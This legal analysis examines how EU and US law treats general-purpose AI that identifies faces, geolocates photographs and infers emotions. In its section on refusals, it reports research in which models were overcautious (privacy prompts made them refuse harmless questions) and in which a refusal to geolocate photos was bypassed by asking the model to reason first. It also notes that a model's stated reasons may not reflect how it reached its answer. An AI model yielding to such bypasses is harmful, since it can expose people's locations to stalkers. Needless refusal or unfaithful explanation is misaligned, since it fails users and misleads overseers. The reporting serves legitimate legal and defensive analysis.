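Article 3(35) of the AI Act defines biometric identification as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with "biometric data of individuals stored in a database". The ban on police use in Article 5(1)(h) and the high-risk list both cover remote biometric identification, which also requires a reference database. A purpose-built system has such a database, but a chatbot that recognises a film star from memory has only its model's weights. Even if encoding the photograph counts as the "specific technical processing" that produces biometric data, applying these rules would still require showing that the weights are a database.

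The first argument against treating a model's weights as a database is that they are not organised like one. The European Commission's 2025 Guidelines, discussing the scraping ban, describe a database as a collection of information "specially organized for rapid search and retrieval by a computer". Nobody can open a model and list the people it can recognise, and there is no entry to look up or delete. The Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems adds that identification involves a comparison against all the records that contain biometric references, and a model has no records. Hamburg's data protection authority similarly argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a stored large language model contains no personal data.

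The argument for treating a model's weights as a database is that they can serve the same function. Training leaves enough information about a film star's face in the weights for a new photograph to produce the right name. The law doesn't require stored pictures, since the European Commission accepts templates and says that a reference database can be "a transformation of biometric template(s)" taken from the internet. Its draft classes as high-risk a tool that names public figures in a broadcaster's archive by comparing them with a reference database. A chatbot could do the same job using only its weights, and the people it named would be no better off. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also rejected the idea in December 2024 that models trained on personal data are always anonymous.

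On the current text, the case against treating weights as a database is stronger. The Board's opinion shows that weights may contain personal data, but a database must also hold something for each person, as even a transformed set of templates does. A court could include weights only by reading "stored in a database" as little more than "learned", and legislators who wanted that meaning could have left the phrase out.

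For now, the resulting gap mostly concerns well-known people. A model has nothing to recall about a stranger, so identifying one requires outside information, usually from a database. But the gap affects people such as local politicians, journalists and activists, and it will widen if models learn to recognise faces from fewer photographs.

Users can supply the reference database themselves. Suppose a shop manager gives a chatbot a folder of named staff pictures and a still from a security camera, and asks who is in the still. The folder is a reference database, and the European Commission says that such a database can contain as few as one person. The Act excludes verification only where the sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and the person in the still has made no such claim. If the manager only asks whether two unnamed pictures show the same man, the answer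 doesn't establish his identity. The draft similarly treats police comparisons of faces within material from a single crime scene as a step before identification.

Reading a name from a badge falls outside the definition of biometric identification. The draft's examples of tools that do not perform it include systems that look for logos on clothing or read number plates.

### When the chatbot can search

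A chatbot that can call other software does not have to rely on what it learned in training to identify someone in a photograph. It can run an ordinary reverse image search, which looks for copies of the same picture, and read the person's name in a caption. This does not compare faces, so it is probably not biometric identification. That reasoning does not apply to a face search engine such as PimEyes, which looks for other pictures of the same face. The European Commission's draft gives the example of investigators who use reverse image search to find a terrorist living undercover, and says that templates taken from the internet can serve as the reference database.

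The 2025 Guidelines were more doubtful. They discuss tools that take a picture of a person and search the internet for matching faces, and call it "questionable" whether the matches would appear in a database at all. That passage is about the scraping ban rather than the definition of identification, but both use the word "database". The later draft has the better argument for face search engines, because such a service can only answer within seconds if it has already indexed many faces.

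| How the chatbot gets the name | Compares faces? | Database? | Biometric identification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls a well-known face | Arguably | Disputed | Probably not |
| Matches named photographs from the user | Yes | Yes, even with one person in it | Probably |
| Reads a badge, caption or shirt | No | No | No |
| Finds a copy of the picture online | No | Not of faces | Probably not |
| Calls a face search engine | Yes | Yes, the engine's index | Probably |

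Identification must also be remote. It nearly always is when someone uploads a picture of a stranger, and the European Commission accepts that online systems can meet this condition. A provider that builds face search into its assistant can't avoid the definition by arguing that the chatbot only forwarded the picture, because the draft assesses linked systems as one. If a customer connects the search engine instead, the customer supplies the purpose of identifying people.

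The difference between memory and search matters most for the police. Article 5(1)(h) bans live remote identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, except to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow it. Suppose an officer at a demonstration uses a phone to photograph a woman and asks an assistant who she is. The 2025 Guidelines say that covertly photographing someone and submitting the picture for an immediate database search may be banned, depending on the circumstances. The officer may break the law if the assistant calls a face search engine. But if the woman is a well-known activist and the assistant names her from memory, the ban probably doesn't apply, because there is no database.

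This is a bad result. The ban exists partly because the feeling of constant surveillance discourages people from demonstrating, and an activist has the same reason to stay at home in both cases. If a court ever stretches the word "database" to include a model's weights, it will most likely be because of a case like this.

The officer could also wait until the evening. Identification after a significant delay isn't banned, but it is classed as high-risk. Under the 2025 Guidelines, a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Article 26(10) requires police to get authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority if they use later identification to search for a particular suspect in an investigation. According to the European Commission's draft, they don't need this authorisation to first identify a potential suspect, provided that objective facts link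 the person to an offence.

Article 5(1)(h) does not apply to shops and employers unless they act on behalf of the police, and the personal-use exclusion exempts someone who looks up a stranger out of curiosity. Data protection law therefore has to cover most everyday identification.

### Scraped faces and training data

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by scraping faces from the internet or security cameras without targeting particular people. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of a tool that gathers faces from social media into a database of several billion images.

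As an example of the banned practice, the 2025 Guidelines describe an unnamed company that works almost exactly like Clearview AI and is obviously modelled on it. Clearview, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the web and sold police forces a service for searching them by face. European authorities had acted against it under the GDPR before the AI Act existed. The Italian, Greek and French regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. They found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting people's biometric data and had not properly informed those people.

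The data used to train vision-language models look similar in some respects. Developers also gather enormous numbers of pictures from the web, without targeting anyone in particular or asking permission from the people in them. CLIP was trained on pictures from the internet, and LAION-5B, a public collection released in 2022, lists more than five billion. Many of the pictures show faces, and many captions contain names.

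It is not entirely clear whether a collection of billions of captioned photographs is a facial recognition database. The 2025 Guidelines say it is enough that a database *can* be used for face recognition, even if it has other purposes, and someone could certainly use such a collection that way. But the Guidelines also exclude collections of faces used to train or test models "where the persons are not identified". That exclusion may not apply to captioned photographs, because a caption that names a politician identifies the politician.

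The Guidelines' other exclusion covers harvesting faces to build models that generate pictures of fictitious people. The Guidelines justify this exclusion by saying that such systems don't lead to the recognition of real people. That reason doesn't apply to a vision-language model that can name celebrities, so a developer of such a model would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

Developers have better arguments. The ban covers only scraping that involves an AI system, and an ordinary web crawler isn't one, though LAION did use CLIP to discard images whose captions didn't match. More importantly, nobody can search a list of captioned pictures by face until someone has extracted and indexed the faces. Such a training set could be used to build a facial recognition database, but so could the web itself. The Commission also recommends reading the bans narrowly. Collecting general training data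 therefore probably falls outside Article 5(1)(e). That would change if a company computed a template for every face in its training set and made the templates searchable.

General-purpose AI agents are more likely to fall under the ban through what they do for customers. A business could tell an agent to go through public profiles, save every face with its name and build an index. The agent would be the AI system doing the scraping, and the business would be breaching the ban on use. Under the 2025 Guidelines, splitting the job into many narrow searches wouldn't avoid the ban if the end result was the same as untargeted scraping. A search for pictures of one named person is targeted, so it falls outside the ban.

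### Illinois and the scan of face geometry

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 avoids several of these difficulties because it can apply without a database. It covers biometric identifiers, which include a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not photographs. Before collecting an identifier, a company must give written notice of the purpose and duration and obtain a written release, as the law firm Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) explains in a case about voice recordings. The duty arises from collecting the scan, whatever the system is for and whether or not it names anyone. People can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation without proving harm.

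Read literally, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act could cover every portrait that someone in Illinois uploads to a chatbot. Whether it does depends largely on whether a general-purpose model's encoding of a picture counts as a scan of face geometry, a question courts have so far addressed for narrower tools. In *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*, Cahoy reports that the court in the American litigation against Clearview distinguished the photograph, which the law doesn't protect, from the facial geometry extracted from it. Companies therefore can't escape the law just because they started from ordinary photographs.

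Two other rulings help the developers of general-purpose models. *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (Maatman, Donoho and Zmick, 2024) reports that Judge Sunil Harjani dismissed a suit against X Corp. over software that detects pornographic images, because the software neither recognised faces nor recorded facial measurements. The Lyon Firm's *AI Genetic and Biometric Data Capture* describes a ruling on Meta's "face signatures", numerical representations that the company computed from faces in photographs. The court held that data counts as a biometric identifier only if it can identify a person, and the signatures could not. This requirement is similar to the GDPR's condition about identification, which the AI Act leaves out.

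Plaintiffs have also challenged the training of general models. Knowing Machines' *PM v. OpenAI* summarises a complaint claiming that OpenAI took facial geometry from scraped photographs to build its image generator DALL-E. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports on a group of suits in which journalists and audiobook narrators claim that Google and other companies extracted voiceprints from recordings to build their foundation models. These plaintiffs face a difficulty that Clearview's opponents did not, because a company that sells face search has to compute a template for each face, whereas a developer can train a general model without isolating any individual face.

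*Adams v. Google* is the most direct test of how the law applies to a chatbot. In late 2025 John Adams uploaded a close-up of his face to Google's Gemini and asked for a professional profile picture with a suit, tidier hair and less darkness under the eyes. According to the radio station Cities 92.9, he claims that Gemini scanned his face to make the edits without the notice and written consent that the law requires. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), a map of pending cases, showed that in May 2026 the suit was before Judge Harjani, who had dismissed the case against X.

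Adams has a better argument than the plaintiff in that earlier case. Software can detect nudity without recording a face's distinctive features, but a model that edits a picture to show someone wearing a suit has to preserve the features that make the person recognisable. Google can reply that those features are mixed into an encoding of the whole picture, and that nobody could use that encoding to identify Adams. That reply may be enough if the court follows the ruling on Meta's face signatures.

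The argument would be less convincing if the person in the selfie were famous. A model that can name a film star has information linking the star's face to a name, so its encoding of the star's picture can arguably identify someone, while its encoding of Adams's picture cannot. Illinois law would then protect celebrities better than private individuals against the same model. The EU's database requirement has the opposite effect.

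## Working out where a photograph was taken

A photograph can reveal where someone lives or works even if it shows no face. CLIP could already guess locations from photographs without being trained to do so. Few technology-specific rules cover this ability. The laws that come closest were written for phone signals or apply to personal data in general.

### PIGEON and o3

In 2023 a team at Stanford built a model for this one task (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, *PIGEON*). They divided the world into cells, partly along administrative borders, and trained the model to choose the right cell for each picture. They started from CLIP and trained it further on captions generated from geographic data, such as the region, the climate or the side of the road people drive on.

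Haas and colleagues gave partial credit for guesses near the correct cell. Ordinary training would treat all incorrect cells as equally wrong, so a guess of Belgium for a Dutch street would count as badly as a guess of Peru. They set each cell's target score at exp(−d/75), where d is the distance in kilometres from the true location to that cell's centre, minus the distance to the correct cell's centre. The correct cell scores 1, a cell 75 km farther away scores 0.37, and a cell 750 km farther away scores almost 0.

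PIGEON guessed within 25 km of the correct location 40.4% of the time when given panoramas of four Street View images. It ranked in the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of Street View scenes, and won all six games against one of the world's best professionals.

Haas and colleagues published their code but not the trained weights. NPR's *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts* (2023) reports that they withheld the weights because of the risks to privacy. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told NPR that removing GPS tags from photographs might no longer protect people who post them online. PIGEON's only use was to locate photographs, so the team could withhold that ability without depriving anyone of others.

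OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. They can enlarge parts of a picture while working on an answer and then search the web for what they find. heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* notes that OpenAI's announcement described this kind of image analysis without mentioning location. Users soon discovered that ChatGPT could work out where ordinary photographs were taken, and posting the results became a craze.

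*Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) describes how easily a subscriber paying $20 a month could upload a photograph without obvious landmarks and ask for a guess. Willison had to turn off ChatGPT's memory first, because the model otherwise used details from earlier conversations. Some of the most startling examples people posted may therefore have relied partly on such details, although heise online had the impression that the model did not use them.

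Willison (2025) also reports a more careful trial by Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player. o3 narrowly beat Patterson on total score over five rounds, although it made the better guess in only two of them. When Patterson added false GPS coordinates for Bangkok to a picture of a coffee-growing region in the Andes, o3 rejected them because they didn't fit the scene.

Models could locate photographs before the craze began. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos*, the news site TechCrunch found that GPT-4o, an earlier model, gave the same correct answer as o3 more often than not. Haas and colleagues had already listed GPT-4 with vision among the models that people had used for geolocation in 2023. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect this ability, even if it didn't set out to build it.

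OpenAI told TechCrunch that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more useful for accessibility, research and identifying locations in emergencies. It said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information and that it acted against abuse of its privacy policies.

### How close the guesses come

Accuracy depends heavily on the photographs and on what counts as close. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four collections of images, after removing all location metadata. GPT-4.1 did best on a collection resembling social media posts, placing 61% of the pictures within 1 km. On street views from around the world it placed only 11.6% within 100 km, and no other model did better.

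Much of that difference probably comes from text in the pictures. About 85% of the pictures in the social media collection contain some, such as a shop sign or a menu, and a model that reads a restaurant's name can often look up or recall its address. The 61% figure is therefore a fair estimate for a picture taken outside a café, but not for one taken on a country road.

In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on the kind of pictures that would interest a stalker. They first used 50 Google Maps images of people in front of private homes, mostly in large American cities, with the faces blurred. o3 placed 60% of the images within one mile of the correct location and 84% within five miles, relying most often on the street layout and the design of the front yard. These figures somewhat overstate what a stalker could achieve, because the researchers put the question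 in several ways and counted only the most accurate answer for each picture, whereas a stalker wouldn't know which answer was closest.

Their later test, DoxBench, is more useful for legal purposes. It uses 500 photographs that the researchers took on their own phones and measures how often a guess falls within 1,850 feet of the correct location, the distance used in California's privacy law. With one guess per picture, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 19.7% of the time, GPT-5 17.4% and o3 14.7%. Non-experts recruited online succeeded 6.0% of the time. With three guesses, GPT-5 succeeded 22.0% of the time.

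Users can also improve a model's guesses. *Mission* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that general models were often inaccurate, partly because they relied too much on landmarks. The team then built Ethan, a framework that guides a model step by step through clues such as terrain and architecture. They used 30,000 pictures for training and 20,000 for testing. Ethan placed 28.7% of the test pictures within 1 km of where they were taken and 59.2% within 25 km. A provider that tests only the model alone could miss how accurately a customer can locate pictures with such a framework.

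All these results predate the models of 2026. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol and found that specialised tools had looked better than they were. Many of these tools compare a picture with a large reference collection. In one popular set of test photographs from Flickr, 75% of the pictures came from people who also had pictures in that collection. If the collection includes someone's photographs of Porto, a tool can place another of their Porto photographs by recognising the photographer's camera and habits rather than the city.

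Jiang and colleagues removed other pictures by the photographers who took the test pictures from the collection that the specialised tools searched. GeoRanker, the best of these tools, then placed 12.1% of the test pictures within 1 km of where they were taken, compared with 25.1% when the team removed the same number of pictures at random. The general models didn't search the collection, so their scores stayed the same: 24.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. They also had the two highest scores on a set of street views, where Gemini named the right country 66.4% of the time.

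Google and OpenAI don't disclose everything their models trained on, and the Flickr pictures have been public for years, so the general models may also have benefited from training on some of them. Both models are from their companies' cheaper lines, and the strongest models may well do better. Even so, a person who wants to find out where a stranger's photograph was taken now has little reason to look for a specialised tool.

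### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't ban working out where someone took a photograph, and its bans on uses of biometric data don't cover a picture of an empty street. This is also true for purpose-built tools, so a company could turn the Stanford team's work into a finished product, advertise it as a way to work out where strangers' pictures were taken, and not breach Article 5 on that ground.

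Liu and colleagues suggest that the Act may classify such systems as high-risk if they significantly affect fundamental rights, for example by enabling stalking. That overstates the Act's reach, because a system that seriously affects rights is high-risk only if its intended use is on the high-risk list.

Annex III covers a few uses of geolocation indirectly. It includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and systems that help authorities examine asylum applications and the evidence in them. If an asylum office bought a tool to check whether an applicant's photographs were taken in a particular village, the tool would probably be high-risk. An advertiser that geolocated the same photographs would face no comparable duties under the Act.

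### When a landscape becomes personal data

Outside those few uses, the GDPR is the main law that applies in Europe. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and lists location data as something that can identify a person. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person.

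Suppose a photograph shows an empty bay with a wooden jetty. In an archive that doesn't record the photographer, it is information about a bay. If Marta posts it under her own name with the words "here until Sunday", the link to her makes it personal data, although her readers may not know which bay it is. A model that names the bay makes the picture much more revealing, because the name shows where Marta is staying this week.

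Suppose an anonymous account posts the view from a kitchen window. A model identifies the street and the likely building, and only four flats face that way. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Ten years ago, finding that window might have taken an expert several days. As chatbots make the search easier, more anonymous pictures count as personal data without any change to the law.

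Recital 26 therefore works better for unplanned capabilities than a list of named technologies does, but its application is uncertain. A company that holds a million unlabelled street photographs can't easily tell which of them have become personal data since last year's models came out.

A wrong guess can still be personal data. If a company records that Marta lives in a street where she has never been, the record is still about her, and the GDPR entitles her to have it corrected. Liu and colleagues point out that Article 9, which restricts the processing of data about sensitive matters such as health and political opinions, may also apply if a picture places someone at a clinic or a political rally.

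A business that wants to work out where its customers' photographs were taken therefore needs a legal basis, such as consent, and must tell the customers what it is doing. It could instead claim a legitimate interest, but it would have to weigh that interest against the customers' rights, and few people who send in holiday pictures for printing would expect the company to work out where they live.

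The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, as the AI Act does for deployers. Someone who privately looks up where a former partner took a selfie may fall within the exemption, though criminal law on stalking may still apply. Publishing the address online falls outside it, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* in 2003 that putting personal data on the open internet goes beyond household activity. Under Recital 18, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, which could include a chatbot's provider. The recital doesn't address whether such a company must stop users from locating other people.

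Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in February 2026, examines this problem of responsibility. The campaign group worked with university researchers, including members of Grainge's team, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the project. The risks it identifies include stalking, discriminatory policing and social media companies making money from locations they infer. It finds gaps in accountability for vision-language models and calls for harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance.

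Two of its observations help explain why existing rights may achieve little here. Most people don't know that widely available tools can work out where their pictures were taken, and outsiders find it hard to understand how closed models reach their answers. Under the GDPR, the person in a picture has rights against whoever decided to locate it, but will rarely learn that anyone did, and so will have nobody to complain about. The provider is easier to find, but it can reply that the user chose the picture and asked the question.

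### What 1,850 feet means

American state laws are more specific about location than the GDPR. California defines precise geolocation as data "derived from a device" that a business uses, or intends to use, to locate a consumer within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). Virginia's definition covers information "derived from technology", including GPS coordinates "or other mechanisms", that directly identifies a person's location to within 1,750 feet (533 metres). According to the news site The Fulcrum, many of the state privacy laws passed by 2023 use the 1,750-foot radius.

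Virginia law classifies precise geolocation as sensitive data and requires a company to get consent before processing it. In California, consumers can tell a business to limit what it does with such data. Both laws apply only to businesses that meet certain thresholds, so they don't cover an individual stalker.

A California court could reasonably decide either way on whether a location guessed from a photograph is "derived from a device." A phone took the picture, and the model derived the location from the picture. But the phrase ordinarily means that the device itself supplies the location, as a phone does when it records its GPS position. If any picture from a phone were enough, the law would protect a new photograph but not a scan of an old print showing the same house, though a scanner is also a device. Virginia's law uses the word "technology," which plainly includes an AI model.

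Virginia's definition is harder to meet in other respects. It requires information that directly identifies where a person is, but a model only estimates where a camera was. A selfie outside the user's front door comes close to meeting this requirement, but an undated picture of a street does not. Virginia also excludes the content of communications, and this exclusion may cover a photograph in a private message.

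The two laws also treat mistakes differently. Suppose a retailer has a chatbot guess customers' home addresses from their pictures, and the chatbot gives an address 10 miles from the right one. California's definition may still apply, because the retailer intended to locate the customer within a small area. Virginia's does not, because it requires the location to be accurate as well as precise. If GPT-5's result on DoxBench held for 10,000 customers, about 1,740 of the guesses would fall within the distance set by California's definition, and the retailer couldn't tell which ones.

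Both laws exclude publicly available information, so it is unclear whether they cover a location worked out from a photograph that a customer posted publicly. The better view is that they do, because the customer published a picture of a garden and not its coordinates. This view is stronger if most viewers couldn't have worked out the location. A business could still argue that the customer published everything in the photograph.

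Research results at larger distances are weak evidence of whether a model can place a photograph within either statutory radius. The table compares the areas of the circles, and its last two columns give the share of each circle that a circle of the statutory size would cover.

| Distance from the true location | Area of the circle | Share within California's distance | Share within Virginia's distance |
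|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 feet (Virginia) | 0.89 km² | 100% | 100% |
| 1,850 feet (California) | 1.00 km² | 100% | 89% |
| 1 km | 3.14 km² | 32% | 28% |
| 1 mile | 8.14 km² | 12% | 11% |

In Luo and colleagues' first test, o3 placed 30 of the 50 pictures within one mile. If those 30 guesses had been spread evenly over a circle with a one-mile radius, only three or four of them, about 7% of all the pictures, would have fallen within the distance set by California's law. Real guesses tend to cluster around recognisable places, so the true figure could be much higher or somewhat lower. Placing a picture within one mile is therefore poor evidence that the guess was precise enough to meet the law's definition.

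Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of the Flickr pictures within 1 km, so 24.3% is the upper limit for California's distance of 1,850 feet. If those guesses were spread evenly over the 1 km circle, about 8% of the pictures would be placed within 1,850 feet. DoxBench measures accuracy at California's distance directly, and its scores show that in 2025 models could already locate a substantial minority of ordinary photographs within that distance.

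### Refusals, blurring and edited pictures

Providers can train a model to refuse to locate photographs. Grainge and colleagues found that o4-mini failed to give usable coordinates 61% of the time and o3 33% of the time, and many of o4-mini's failures were plain refusals. These failures lowered both models' scores for accuracy within 1 km. But o3 named the right city more often, on average, than any other model tested, so its modest score at short distances understates its ability.

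How often a model refuses depends a great deal on the request and the picture. GPT-4o failed to answer 11% of the time when Grainge and colleagues asked it for a "speculative guess", but on DoxBench it gave a checkable location for only 13% of the photographs. When Luo and colleagues then told it to reason about the visual clues before answering, with three guesses allowed, it gave a checkable location for 94% of the pictures it had previously left unanswered. About 12% of those pictures had a guess within California's distance. A determined user can therefore get around this safeguard by asking the model to reason first.

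An alternative to refusing outright is to limit how precisely the assistant may locate a photograph. A user might allow it to name the city but not the restaurant. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a second model could monitor a conversation and intervene when the answers became too specific. Existing models could judge fairly well whether an answer revealed a country or city, but they needed further training on labelled examples to recognise more precise disclosures.

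Luo and colleagues tried five defences and found none satisfactory. Llama Guard 4, a safety-screening model, labelled the pictures as safe every time. Instructions to protect privacy led models to refuse harmless questions while still answering risky ones. Blurring the most telling clues left others visible. In an earlier demonstration, hiding the steel cross on a church in Suzhou stopped o3 from naming the church, but o3 still identified the city from the water and the skyline. Adding calculated noise to the image suppressed the answers but made the model worse at reading text. Random noise helped only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture.

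Newer tools edit a picture before its owner posts it. *Not Where You Think* (2026) proposes changes that reduce what a reasoning model can infer while keeping the picture useful, and *GeoCloak* (2026) alters clues at the edges of the scene. These tools leave the work to the person at risk and can't help with pictures already online.

Researchers also disagree with legislators about how accurate a guess must be to threaten privacy. *VeilLens* (2026), which tests protection on 500 street scenes from 18 European cities, measures guesses at distances as short as 0.5 km but treats any guess within 10 km as a privacy failure, a radius almost 18 times California's. The stricter standard makes sense for someone hiding from a violent partner, who may be in danger once the partner knows which town to search.

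### Checking where news pictures come from

The same ability helps journalists check whether a picture matches its caption. If a post says a photograph shows a missile strike in one city, a model can compare the road layout, signs and buildings with that city and suggest other cities that fit better. A person can then confirm the match against satellite images. Privacy International accepts that geolocation can support investigative journalism and robotics, and Grainge and colleagues mention disaster response, navigation and teaching geography.

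Grainge and colleagues found that the models were best at locating the pictures that matter most for privacy and worst at locating the plain street scenes that many public-interest uses involve. This weakened the case for leaving the ability unrestricted in 2025. It weakens the case less for newer models if they can also locate plain streets, and the street-view results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that they can often at least name the country.

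Limiting every answer to the city would protect many people at home, but it would hinder much of this verification work. A reporter checking a photograph of a bombed apartment block needs the exact building, as does a stalker with a photograph of someone's balcony. The provider can't tell from the picture alone which of them is asking. A provider could instead withhold precise locations by default and give them to newsrooms and rescue services through verified accounts. Freelancers and volunteers, who do much of this checking, might struggle to qualify.

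## Inferring emotions, beliefs and sexual orientation

Article 5 of the AI Act does not ban geolocation, but it does restrict inferences about people's emotions, beliefs and sexual orientation. Point (f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. Point (g) bans using biometric data to sort individuals by their supposed race, political views, union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A general-purpose model can guess at all of these from a person's face, voice or written text. The European Commission interprets both bans as covering inferences from faces and voices but not from written text.

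### Does the emotion ban cover text?

The high-risk list and the transparency rules use the term defined in Article 3(39), which covers inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Point (f) doesn't use that term or mention biometric data.

In its 2025 Guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only emotion inference from biometric data, to match the other emotion rules. The ban therefore does not cover software that judges an article's tone from its wording. The Commission's 2026 draft on high-risk systems likewise does not treat typed text as biometric data, even when software analyses the writing style. However, an applicant's typing rhythm on an online form is biometric data.

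Recital 44, which explains the ban, supports this reading because it attributes the danger to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. A ban that also covered text would have odd results. Inferring anger from an email would be illegal in an office but not even high-risk elsewhere. Using an assistant that warned an employee that a draft sounded angry could bring one of the Act's highest fines. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), which the American privacy group EPIC sent to the Dutch data protection authority before the Commission's Guidelines appeared, already described the ban as based on biometric data.

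The main argument against reading a biometric data condition into point (f) is that legislators had a defined term available and didn't use it. They mentioned biometric data in the next point, (g), so they knew how to include the condition. The sentence in Recital 44 that states the ban also omits the condition. The reasons for the ban, weak science and the power that employers and schools hold over people, apply to written answers too.

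The Commission also uses the definition selectively, to narrow the ban to biometric data and to widen it to intentions, which point (f) doesn't mention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers inferring an intention, such as an employee's plan to resign, from facial expressions on video calls. Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, favours the wider reading because it fits the purpose of protecting workers.

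The Commission's reading of the biometric condition will probably prevail, since the recital supports it and the alternative would ban ordinary office software. Its weakest point is its example, which concerns the tone of an article. A court might be less willing to exclude from the ban a system that goes through a named employee's messages to find out whether she is unhappy.

### An applicant who seems "emotionally unstable"

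Suppose an employer asks a general assistant whether Nora, a job applicant, is emotionally unstable. The European Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace, so this is clearly a workplace case. *Governing Mental-State Inference* uses a similar case to show that the same conclusion about the same person can fall under different rules depending on the data used to reach it.

The ban probably covers the question about Nora's emotional stability, though less clearly than it would cover "Was she nervous?" The employer could object that emotional instability is a personality trait, not an emotion, because the Act's examples of emotions are passing states such as anger, shame and amusement. But the Commission interprets emotions broadly and doesn't let companies avoid the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. An assistant would also struggle to judge Nora's stability from a short interview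 without judging whether she seemed anxious or angry.

| What the assistant receives | Biometric data? | Does the ban apply, on the Commission's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the interview | Yes: face, posture and movement | Probably |
| Voice recording | Yes: tone, pitch and volume | Probably |
| Transcript of that recording | No | No |
| Written answers | No | No |
| Written answers with typing rhythm | Yes: the rhythm | Probably |

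Whether the ban applies depends on a small difference in how a product handles the voice recording. If the assistant listens to the recording, it can use a tremor in Nora's voice. If other software first turns the recording into text, the assistant receives only her words, and the ban no longer applies. The employer may not know which method a product uses.

The written version is also regulated. Under the European Commission's draft, a system intended to score applicants' written or spoken answers is high-risk because it evaluates candidates. The duties for high-risk systems don't begin until December 2027, though, and they depend on the system's intended purpose. Although Nora may lose the job either way, an employer who gets the verdict from an essay mainly has to worry about data protection and employment law until then, while one who gets it from a video risks a fine under Article 5.

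Written answers may not be better evidence. *Governing Mental-State Inference* describes a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used people's old Facebook posts to estimate their scores on five broad personality traits, including one related to emotional stability. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own reports, which means they accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.29 squared). Newer models may do better, but an employer would need far stronger evidence than this to reject a particular applicant.

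### When one model sees, hears and reads

Many current assistants accept video, sound and text together and compute one answer from all of them. If the answer is that Nora is unstable, it may be based on what she said, how she said it or how tired she looked. The employer can't tell how much each contributed. The model can give reasons, but they may not match how it computed the answer.

The definition requires an inference "on the basis of" biometric data, without specifying how much the inference must depend on that data. Any real contribution should be enough. Otherwise an employer could avoid the ban by attaching a transcript to the video. An employer also shouldn't be able to avoid it by telling the assistant to consider only Nora's words, because it's hard to check whether the assistant complied. An employer who wants to stay outside the ban can submit the transcript alone.

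Splitting the work between two models raises a similar problem. The first could describe the video, noting that Nora frowns, speaks quickly and looks away, and the second could infer from this description that she is unstable. Together they infer an emotion from a face, even though the first only detects apparent expressions, which the Act permits, and the second receives only text. The draft treats linked systems as one, and this approach should apply here too, although the Commission wrote it for the high-risk rules.

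Marassi warns that developers may use the exclusion for apparent expressions as a loophole. The exclusion is hard to apply when a recruiter receives only a count of Nora's frowns and draws her own conclusion about Nora's emotions. The European Commission considers such expressions covered once they are "used for identifying or inferring emotions", which could include the recruiter's use of the count. But point (f) bans AI systems that infer emotions, and here the recruiter makes the inference.

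The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers tools that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcription software. Almost every ability of a general assistant is secondary in this sense. The purpose is clear if an employer asks about emotions, but less clear if a meeting assistant adds, unprompted, that a colleague "sounded irritated". An employer who didn't expect this has a reasonable defence the first time, but a much weaker one after reading such remarks every week.

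A single recording can also contain people whom the law treats differently. The Commission allows a call centre to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees' voices. An assistant that summarises the mood of a whole call may assess the employee's emotions as well as the customer's. The call centre would need to separate the two voices and have the assistant assess only the customer's.

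### Medical and safety reasons

Point (f) has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the European Commission interprets narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a medical device that carries the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. General assistants aren't normally sold as medical devices, so an employer can't turn one into a therapy tool by asking it therapeutic questions. Monitoring employees' general well-being or looking for burnout or depression doesn't qualify for the medical exception either.

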